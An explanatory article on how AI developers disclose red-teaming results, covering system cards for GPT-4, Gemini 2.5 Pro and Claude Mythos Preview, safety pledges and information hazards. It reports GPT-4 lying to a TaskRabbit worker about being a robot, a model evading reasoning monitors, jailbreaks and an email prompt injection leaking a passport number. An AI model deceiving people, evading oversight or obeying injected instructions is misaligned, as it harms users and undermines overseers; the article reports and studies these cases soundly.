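# Disclosure of AI red teaming results: system cards, confidentiality and transparency

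## Red teaming results and the GPT-4 system card

Red teaming means attacking or probing an AI model to find harmful abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. The name comes from military exercises and computer security, where a "red team" plays the enemy. AI developers red-team their models before release, using their own staff and outsiders they pay or invite, and the largest developers publish some of what they learn. How much they should publish, and who should see the rest, is disputed.

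Red teaming produces several kinds of record. The rawest is a word-for-word transcript of the tester's prompts and the model's answers. A tester who runs many attacks can also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got the model to do something its developer had trained it to refuse. Developers often report the share of attacks the model withstood instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, gives a figure of 99.79% for an automated test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. The remaining 0.21% matters when an attacker can try many times. If each try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made a thousand tries would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9979^1000, or about 88%.

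Testers also score models on dangerous capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The most expensive evidence comes from comparing people who attempt a task with the model to people who have only a search engine or textbooks. Researchers call the difference "uplift", and it is the closest measure of whether the model makes anyone more dangerous.

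Some of these records would help an attacker far more than others. The transcript of a successful attack comes close to instructions for repeating it. A success rate alone hardly helps an attacker, but a reader who has only the rate must trust the developer's account of how the testers got it.

A developer can publish its red teaming results, share them in confidence with governments or other trusted parties, or keep them to itself. People who favour publication want outsiders to be able to check a company's safety claims and compare its model with others. People who favour secrecy want to keep information hazards, such as working attacks and hints about which attacks are worth trying, away from those who would use them. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Confidential sharing is a compromise, but the public has to trust the people who see the results.

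### From model cards to system cards

The documents that now report red teaming results descend from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted developers to attach a short standard document to each model, stating its intended uses, test results and limits, so that buyers, policymakers and other developers could compare models on more than average accuracy. The proposal was about fairness, and separate results for different groups of people were central to it because a classifier can do well on average and badly for one group. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the original's nine headings: basic facts about the model, its intended use, factors that might change its performance, the measures chosen, test data, training data,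 numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice. It also relays a complaint that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

None of the nine headings covers what happens when somebody attacks the model. The form suits a classifier with one job, such as the smile detector and toxic-comment detector that Mitchell's group used as examples. A general chatbot has no single intended use, and the harm it can do depends partly on things outside the model, such as usage rules, filters and monitoring for abuse. A system card is a developer's public report on the risks, safety tests and safeguards of a released AI system, and it covers these outside factors as well as the model. Some companies still call theirs a model card.

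The term "system card" predates GPT-4; Meta used it in February 2022 for an explanation of how Instagram ranks its feed. Two months later, OpenAI published a document on the risks and limitations of its image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites that document alongside the company's system cards. In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI acknowledged taking inspiration from the existing concepts of "model cards and system cards".

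### What OpenAI published about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that included the *GPT-4 System Card* at the end. The company had begun recruiting outside testers in August 2022, when the model finished training. More than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, disinformation, fairness, alignment research, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI conceded that it had chosen people with research or industry credentials, typically with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

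The testers worked on early versions of the model. The system card mainly compares one of these, GPT-4-early, with GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released. OpenAI had trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions but with minimal safety measures. It left the raw base model out of the card because, it said, experts had found that model hard to use.

On weapons, the red team put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and without loss of accuracy. The model could re-engineer some harmful compounds that were already public, but the testers could not get it to design new ones, and its longer answers tended to contain more errors. This was a rudimentary uplift comparison. The card omits how many questions the testers asked, how many people took part and how much time they saved on average, so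 readers can tell very little about the size of the effect.

The cybersecurity testers found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It was better at drafting phishing emails if the user already knew something about the target. In chemistry, one tester connected the model to a literature search, a molecule database and a purchasing check, then had it look for purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The tester then ordered one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI said it did not know why, and noted that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

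The best-known test came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent evaluator METR. ARC checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and computing resources without help. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, and gave it tasks such as phishing a particular person or hiding its traces on a server. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

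ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not train the model further for the task (fine-tuning), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI disclosed both limits and added that ARC would need to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make "a reliable judgement". OpenAI had already decided to release the model when it published this. If the test had been kept secret, outsiders would have had no way to notice these gaps.

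To show the effect of its safety work, OpenAI compared answers from an early version of GPT-4 and the launch version. The main comparison uses seven prompts, including requests for cheap ways to kill many people, a chemical synthesis, unlicensed guns and help with money laundering. GPT-4-launch refuses six. The seventh asks for an antisemitic statement that Twitter's moderators would not detect, and the model responds by expressing dislike of followers of Judaism. In another comparison, both versions write a program that rates attractiveness by race and sex, though the later one adds a caveat. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing failures of the version it was about to sell. However, it described the examples as "cherry picked", so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them. They need aggregate figures for that, such as the 82% drop from GPT-3.5 in the model's tendency to answer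 requests for disallowed content.

OpenAI fairly consistently reported that the model gave a dangerous answer but removed the part somebody could use. It replaced the name of the chemical with a placeholder and blanked out the websites for guns and money laundering. For four of the seven prompts, the display omits GPT-4-early's answer entirely and refers the reader to an appendix. There, OpenAI replaced the synthesis with a bracketed note that the model produced mostly correct instructions. But it printed in full an answer about where to find the genetic sequences of anthrax toxins, because the information was already online and too general to recreate anything.

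By contrast, the main *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say which reason applied to which omission. The reasons may overlap. In the system card, OpenAI worried that racing between developers would erode safety standards, and on that view anything that helps a rival catch up also harms safety. That argument would justify withholding nearly everything, which is a reason to be wary of it. OpenAI did plan to share further technical details with additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

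### Two pledges

Until this point, companies had decided for themselves whether to publish. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including a promise to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to cover the companies' safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They were also to cover significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of red teaming, described as "adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The companies separately promised to share information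 about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, South Korea, Europe and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of such models, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate ...". They should still share what they withhold from the public with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

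The Seoul text is looser than the White House one in that it never mentions red teaming results by name and adds commercial sensitivity as a reason to withhold information. It is stricter in that companies should weigh secrecy against the benefit to society and share withheld material with somebody outside the company. Neither text appoints anyone to judge whether an exception applies, and neither sets a deadline for publishing reports. The lack of a deadline mattered in 2025, when critics accused Google of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

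### A system card in late 2026

System cards have since become routine and long. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later, and each company had issued another by the third week of November.

The GPT-6 Astra card has chapters on training data, use of the model inside the company, model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment, monitorability and "preparedness". Most of the red teaming is in the robustness chapter. OpenAI first tried a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts that aim to get past a model's training to refuse. Other AI models wrote them, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist one particular attacker. OpenAI then ran attackers that adjust their approach over several turns.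 To account for repeated tries, it counted the model as successful only if every one of a given number of attempts failed. These jailbreak tests left out the filters that protect the public product, so they measure only one layer of defence. The prompt injection tests follow, some run with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks.

The monitorability chapter reports more red teaming, in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the systems that read its written reasoning and found that it sometimes could. Most of the rest of the card covers other kinds of test. The safety chapter reports scores for answers to difficult conversations drawn from real use. The alignment chapter includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. It also includes evaluations by the UK AI Security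 Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. The preparedness chapter contains the dangerous capability evaluations and is named after OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules on which test results require which safeguards. Astra reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI also keeps a change log for the card. Within three weeks of release, it corrected the scores it had first published for Astra on a health test it had misconfigured, and expanded its discussion of what the alignment tests could not establish.

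Anthropic's November card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card summarizes training, then covers the evaluations required by Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, including those on biological threats and a report by METR on the model's capabilities. It then covers cybersecurity, safeguards and harmlessness, and "agentic safety", meaning the model's conduct when it acts through software tools. It also assesses the model's own welfare. The early chapters are mainly dangerous capability evaluations, and the clearest place to look for red teaming is the agentic safety section, where Anthropic reports on prompt injection.

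Testers now publish some results themselves. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its outer biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused these requests throughout testing. SecureBio delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its own account on 2 December.

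## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model released before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The company published no safety results that day. It released them in stages over the next twelve weeks, and took five months to name any of the outside testers.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Dangerous capability results | Outside testing |
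|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, with no safety report | None | No mention |
| 16 April | Short model card | None | No mention |
| 28 April | Longer model card | Tests in four areas | A mention, without names |
| Mid-June | Full technical report | Newer scores, same four areas | Findings by area, without names |
| 29 August | Statement to the press | Nothing new | UK AI Security Institute and three companies |

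### What Google published

Google first argued that the model was too unfinished to need a report. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google releases such models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, then publishes a model card when the production version launches. She added that the company had already run safety tests. However, TIME reported that Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, a few days before Doshi spoke. The experimental release was also the same model as the later "preview" version. The card Google published for the preview on 16 April used benchmark scores from the experimental model of 25 March, and Google later renamed the preview to match.

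That card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), came 22 days after access began. Most of it covers training, hardware and benchmarks. For safety, Google gave five automated scores, each only as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, such as a 3.6% drop in rule-breaking answers to text prompts. Without a starting rate, readers could not tell whether violations were rare or common. Google also listed red teaming by human specialists and automated attackers, and the dangerous capability evaluations in its Frontier Safety Framework, but gave no results for any of them. It said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

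The dangerous capability results appeared on 28 April, 34 days after the release, when Google expanded the card. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, AI research, and "deceptive alignment", which here means the ability to understand and evade human oversight. In each area Google sets a "critical capability level", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards, and a lower alert threshold that serves as an early warning. In the 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the March model reaches no critical level but reaches the alert threshold for helping people carry out major cyberattacks. On a new set of hacking challenges, it solved 4 of the 12 hard ones, which Google rated at the level of an experienced professional. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and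 speeding up its countermeasures. Reaching the threshold does not make the release reckless, because Google had set it well below the critical level, but the public had been using the model for at least a month without knowing about the result.

Experts graded the model's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They judged some answers precise and potentially actionable, but the model did not reliably get a user past the key bottlenecks. Google left this kind of testing for chemical weapons to outside testers. It published neither their names nor their findings, so readers in May had no expert-graded chemistry result.

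The full technical report, the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), accompanied the finished product. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) announced general availability on 17 June in the blog post *Gemini 2.5*. Google's *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* pointed readers to the technical report, although Fortune magazine later dated the report to late June. By then the model could solve 6 of the 12 hard hacking challenges.

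The June report also contains the first red teaming figures. Google's automated attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce dangerous content that broke Google's policies in 24.3% of cases, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a test of indirect prompt injection, the attacker hid instructions in an email that the user asked Gemini to summarize, and succeeded if Gemini sent back the user's passport number. Google used three automated methods to write these emails, and the best email from each worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61.4%, 63.8% and 30.8% of 500 simulated scenarios. All three rates were far below those for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but figures like these would have been useful in April to anyone connecting the model to an inbox.

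Readers in April had little evidence of the model's safety beyond Google's scores, which changed considerably in later editions. In May, after Google had revised its tests, the drop in violations for the same March model went from 3.6% to 7.0% on text prompts and from 4.2% to 0.8% on image prompts. In June, the drop for the final model was 0.9% on English text, but on image prompts it broke the rules more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 1.8%. Google cautioned that scores from different editions are not comparable and reported no egregious failures on the image prompts.

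The June report has a separate section on outside testing. Google gave civil society groups and companies several weeks of access to the 6 May preview, let them turn its safety filters down or off, and paid them for their time. The testers chose their own methods and wrote their own reports. In one exercise, specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with a set mission and used the model to draw up a plan, which graders marked for scientific and logistical feasibility. They found the model's steps too general to enable a malicious actor. Another group judged the model's capacity for scheming to be similar to that of other models.

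The Gemini Team summarized these findings without scores or names, and Google's own experts decided how severe each problem was. The outside testers examined a version that came six weeks after the public release, and they did not test the final one.

### Did Google break its promises?

In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, argued that companies unable to keep even their most basic transparency promises were releasing models too quickly. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he called the April card "meager" and suggested that results were missing either because Google had not finished its safety testing or because it had adopted a policy of holding them back until full release. The newsletter Transformer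 pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build bioweapons. Google's model was supposedly better than theirs, and outsiders could not tell whether it raised the same risk.

Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had reneged on its commitments, and that it would publish one fuller report for each model family. Bankston worried that this could leave out versions that Google later fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

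In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI accused Google DeepMind, the London-based division that builds Gemini, of violating two of the Seoul commitments. PauseAI's British branch then organised an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, which became public on 29 August. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name every government agency and outside tester involved, with dates. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested the model. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also disclosed that the institute had received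 the model only after the March release.

Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. The case that it did is weakest for the White House pledge to publish reports on significant new models, because that pledge has no deadline and the June report covers most of what Google had agreed to include. Google had also signed up to a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, which commits companies to "publicly report" their systems' capabilities and limitations. That commitment also has no deadline.

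Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, cited the missing deadline in objecting to the lawmakers' letter. He added that Meta and xAI disclosed far less than Google, and that a public launch was a poor moment to focus on because most of the risk comes from companies' internal use of their models.

The pledge's lack of a deadline is a weak defense for Google, since most people would take a promise to report on a release to mean around the time of the release. A company that wanted two or three months could have written that into the pledge. A short grace period has some merit, because a launch-day deadline may push safety staff to rush their tests. But even a month would have covered only the April card. The dangerous capability results would still have been three days late, and the red teaming figures more than seven weeks late.

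Google fares worse under the Seoul commitments. In the first of them, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google has consistently said that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it is unclear whether those tests included the dangerous capability evaluations. In early April its spokesperson mentioned only development evaluations and assurance evaluations (checks by staff outside the model team). In the April card, Google listed the dangerous capability evaluations among tests "held prior to release". In the May edition, it moved them to a separate section, dropped that phrase, and said its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

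Google's framework allows for this. If a model stays below the alert thresholds, Google assumes that its successors will not reach a critical level before the next regular round of tests. So Google may have relied on an older model's scores when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may just as well have finished the new tests in time and edited the card for some other reason. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of this commitment, which seems about right given the public evidence.

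PauseAI alleges that Google explicitly breached another Seoul commitment, which was to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing a model's risks. This charge is better founded, because a company can hardly explain a government's role without saying whether the government had one, and Google did not say this until August. In April it did not answer Nolan and Kahn when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. The July version of *Gemini 2.5* describes bringing in "a government body" as normal practice for much-improved models, but does not name the body or confirm that it tested this one. Google can point out that the commitment requires neither names nor a date, and that the June report explains the outside testing at some length.

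Stein-Perlman partly changed his mind after others pointed out that the UK institute had received the model late. He agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, and added that perhaps he did not care much about these particular commitments.

### Other missing and late reports

OpenAI also delayed or withheld safety reports in 2025. In February it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published the safety report 22 days later, the same interval as for Google's April card. In April it declined to publish one for GPT-4.1. As Kahn and Nolan recount, OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Yet OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had shown some risks, though below the level that would have blocked release. Outsiders could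 not tell whether GPT-4.1 was still below that level. Google relied on the label "experimental" and OpenAI on "not frontier", and each company decides for itself when to apply its label.

Meta published a card for Llama 4 that April, but it was about as short as Google's, and safety researchers criticised it too. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and TIME reported at the end of August that the company had not yet published any safety report for it.

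Surveys give a wider view, although they measure different things. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and marked each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially. Together, the cards used 947 different section names, which makes comparing them laborious.

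The same researchers then built an automated system to grade 50 models. It searched for public documentation and had three language models vote on how complete each topic was. The researchers chose to rely on public documents because the better-known Foundation Model Transparency Index from Stanford University had used information supplied by developers in its May 2024 edition. Leading developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most scored below 60%. A high score means that a company has written about the right topics, but the score doesn't measure how good the tests were or whether the documents were published on time. Red teaming results count for only one point in a hundred. This helps explain how xAI could score so well despite its missing Grok 4 report that year.

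The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, instead lists what each company does well and what it should change. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with "industry-leading transparency" and OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad risk assessment.

Google's own documentation has become fuller. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the material for Gemini 3 and found detailed sections on safety evaluations and on frontier safety, for which the April 2025 model card had included no results. They did not record how soon after release Google published this material.

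Chinese developers disclose much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, only 31 models had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and 9 had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

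The companies may have tested some of these models privately, so the count shows only how little they publish. It also includes all releases, an average of about 95 per company. Many are probably minor models or variants, for which a full safety report would be unusual anywhere, and the companies might do better if only their most capable models were counted.

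## Withholding findings that could help attackers: biological and cyber tests

The companies that published late in 2025 cited product schedules and definitions. A developer may also withhold a result because publishing it could get people hurt. The usual term for this risk is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

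Three of the many types of information hazard Bostrom listed fit red teaming results well. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without being given the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, because an attacker with many options learns which one worries the experts. The size of each hazard depends on how much of a test result the developer publishes.

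| What the developer publishes | What a reader can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The overall conclusion, such as "below our danger threshold" | Almost nothing, though later evidence may contradict it | Little, unless it reveals which model is worth misusing |
| The score | Whether the result fits the conclusion, and how it compares with human experts or older models | A rough idea of what the model is good at |
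| The method | Whether the score means what the developer takes it to mean | Usually little, but a detailed task description can show which steps matter |
| The working prompt or exploit | Whether the finding is real, by repeating it | The ability to repeat it too |

The hard choices about what to publish mostly concern method. Reporting that a dozen biologists had sixteen hours each to complete a task doesn't help attackers, and readers need to know it. A list of the biologists' mistakes would also be useful to readers, but it might help an attacker avoid them.

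### Who can use the information first

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), pointed out that publication helps both attackers and defenders, so what matters is which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the information anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if a fix exists, enough people are working on it, and it can reach everyone at risk. They warned AI researchers against simply borrowing computer security's long-standing disclosure norms, because the harms from AI may be harder to fix.

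A software flaw does well on this test if somebody maintains the software. The finder tells the maintainer privately, sets a deadline for a fix (a "patch"), and then publishes the flaw. Users then learn that they need to install the patch, and the deadline puts pressure on a maintainer who would rather ignore the report. The period after the patch comes out is still dangerous, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw before many users have installed it.

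Defenders usually can't respond quickly to dangerous biological knowledge. Vaccines and treatments take months or years to develop, and nobody can withdraw a technique once it has spread. Companies that make DNA to order are one exception, because they screen orders for dangerous sequences and can improve the screening if they learn that a model helps people evade it. AI developers are another, because they can repair their own filters, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra. But these defenders are few and easy to contact, so a private warning achieves most of what publication would. Publication matters more for a flaw in widely used software, because millions of people may need to install the patch.

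### What a biology report can still include

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a developer's report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

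Most of the criteria concern method. Developers should say what kind of attacker a test concerns, how many questions it has, how they graded the answers, which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were switched on. They should give the uncertainty in the score and a human comparison, or explain why they have none. They should also say which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this beforehand. In a hypothetical example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would mean only that more testing was needed.

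The standard requires developers to print at least one sample question and answer for each test, but lets them black out the dangerous parts. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample that hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows roughly how long the hidden passages are and that the question is of about average difficulty. Readers can still tell that the test demands a detailed plan and goes well beyond textbook facts.

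Developers can also leave out a sensitive detail altogether without losing points if they give it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and confirm in the report that they have done so. The independent party then provides a statement about what it saw. Several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes, which reduces the extra work, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

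STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a bad test if the report lets readers see that it is bad. The first version was written for benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues caution that following it is not enough for reporting on red teaming or uplift studies, which are often more informative.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could secure important software first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described this arrangement as, in many respects, the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged.

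Anthropic nonetheless published a full system card, its first for a model it was not making generally available. The biology chapter gives detailed results as well as a conclusion. More than a dozen experts rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much the model would help somebody develop a catastrophic weapon. The median was 2, the score for a model that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4.

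In another test, biologists without weapons experience wrote a laboratory protocol for producing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. No one produced a complete protocol. Anthropic published the size of each group, the time limit and the number of failures, but not what the failures were. That level of detail seems about right. Its reporting on three automated tests was less helpful, because it gave thresholds and scores but referred readers to earlier system cards for descriptions of the tests. Under STREAM, developers get no credit for information they have left in another document.

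Most of the cyber evidence was in a separate technical post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They reported that, in tests without some of the Firefox browser's defences, the model turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. They also reported thousands of previously unknown flaws that they believed to be serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

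Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the technical details and often the name of the software. They fully described only a few that maintainers had fixed, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. To show how well the model handled harder attacks, they used flaws that had been public, with patches, for over a year. These were a sensible but weaker substitute, because the model might have read about them in training.

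Anthropic promised to release the documents it had mentioned but withheld within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software. Its current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, sets a 90-day deadline for flaws reported in 2026. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is high-severity or critical and 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. It generally waits another 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details, and the policy allows extensions.

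The shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon have similar models and can find the same flaws themselves, but they assume that maintainers can keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws that its models found in open-source software, and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, according to its update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Shevlane and Dafoe's condition that a fix must be available therefore holds for almost any single flaw, but much less well when thousands are reported at once.

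Outsiders have also questioned whether Anthropic keeps to its schedule. About three weeks after the company launched a public dashboard of its findings, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten that were still undisclosed after the 90-day deadline. Anthropic may have had good reasons in each case, but readers could not tell whether it did. By November, the company had disclosed flaws in dozens of projects.

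### Checking claims about hidden flaws

flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticized the system card's cyber chapter for omitting a count of the unknown flaws, a list of them and a false-positive rate. The technical post and later updates filled some of these gaps, but the figures are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's May update, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high-severity or critical, and had confirmed 62.4% as that serious. The same calculation from the severity table on Anthropic's November dashboard gives 96%. That table covers only flaws that Anthropic has entered in its public ledger and that outside firms have reviewed, so the two percentages measure different things, and either one alone could easily mislead a reader.

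Better evidence came from people who had used Mythos Preview. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. The UK AI Security Institute concluded from its own tests that the model was a step up from earlier ones, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

For the flaws it could not describe, Anthropic used cryptographic hashes, which let a company prove later that it held a document on a given date. It works like this:

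1. The company writes a document about the flaw and runs it through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one.
2. The company publishes the string and keeps the document secret. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the document. (Somebody could hash guesses until one matched, but a long technical report is far too hard to guess.)
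3. Once it is safe, the company publishes the document.
4. Anyone can run the document through the same formula. If the result matches the old string, the company must have had that exact document when it published the string, because finding two documents with the same hash is practically impossible.

Carlini and colleagues published 15 such strings in April, and the dashboard listed 7,349 by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how to check a revealed document against its string.

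The strength of the proof of date depends on the evidence of when the hash appeared. Anthropic warns that the dates in its ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A sceptic would need a copy of the page that someone else saved at the time.

A match also does not show that the document is true. A mistaken bug report can be hashed just like a correct one, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files they hashed could even be empty. Somebody still has to read the document and reproduce the flaw. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it, for example because it duplicates a known issue. The hash then stays on the ledger with a "withdrawn" label, but the public does not see the document.

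Hashes are suited to findings that can eventually be published, such as a software flaw that becomes safe to discuss once enough users have installed the patch. A dangerous biological protocol may never be safe to publish, but the company could show the document privately to a reviewer, who could confirm that it matches the hash.

### Other reasons for secrecy

Companies may also withhold safety evidence to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's progress had accelerated with Mythos Preview, so it had to judge whether AI was already dramatically speeding up its research. It attributed the acceleration to human discoveries and called this its most direct piece of evidence, but also the one it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive research. It gave outside reviewers more detail. Protecting research from rivals is reasonable, but here it keeps the public from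 checking the main evidence for an important conclusion.

Publishing a test's questions and answers online can also spoil the test, because a later model may learn them in training and get a high score from memory. Carlini and colleagues saw something similar when Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs of a few old flaws they had asked it to exploit, which was one reason they turned to unknown flaws. The argument for secrecy weakens once models routinely get nearly everything right on a test and developers stop using it. Developers could then publish the questions, unless the content is itself dangerous.

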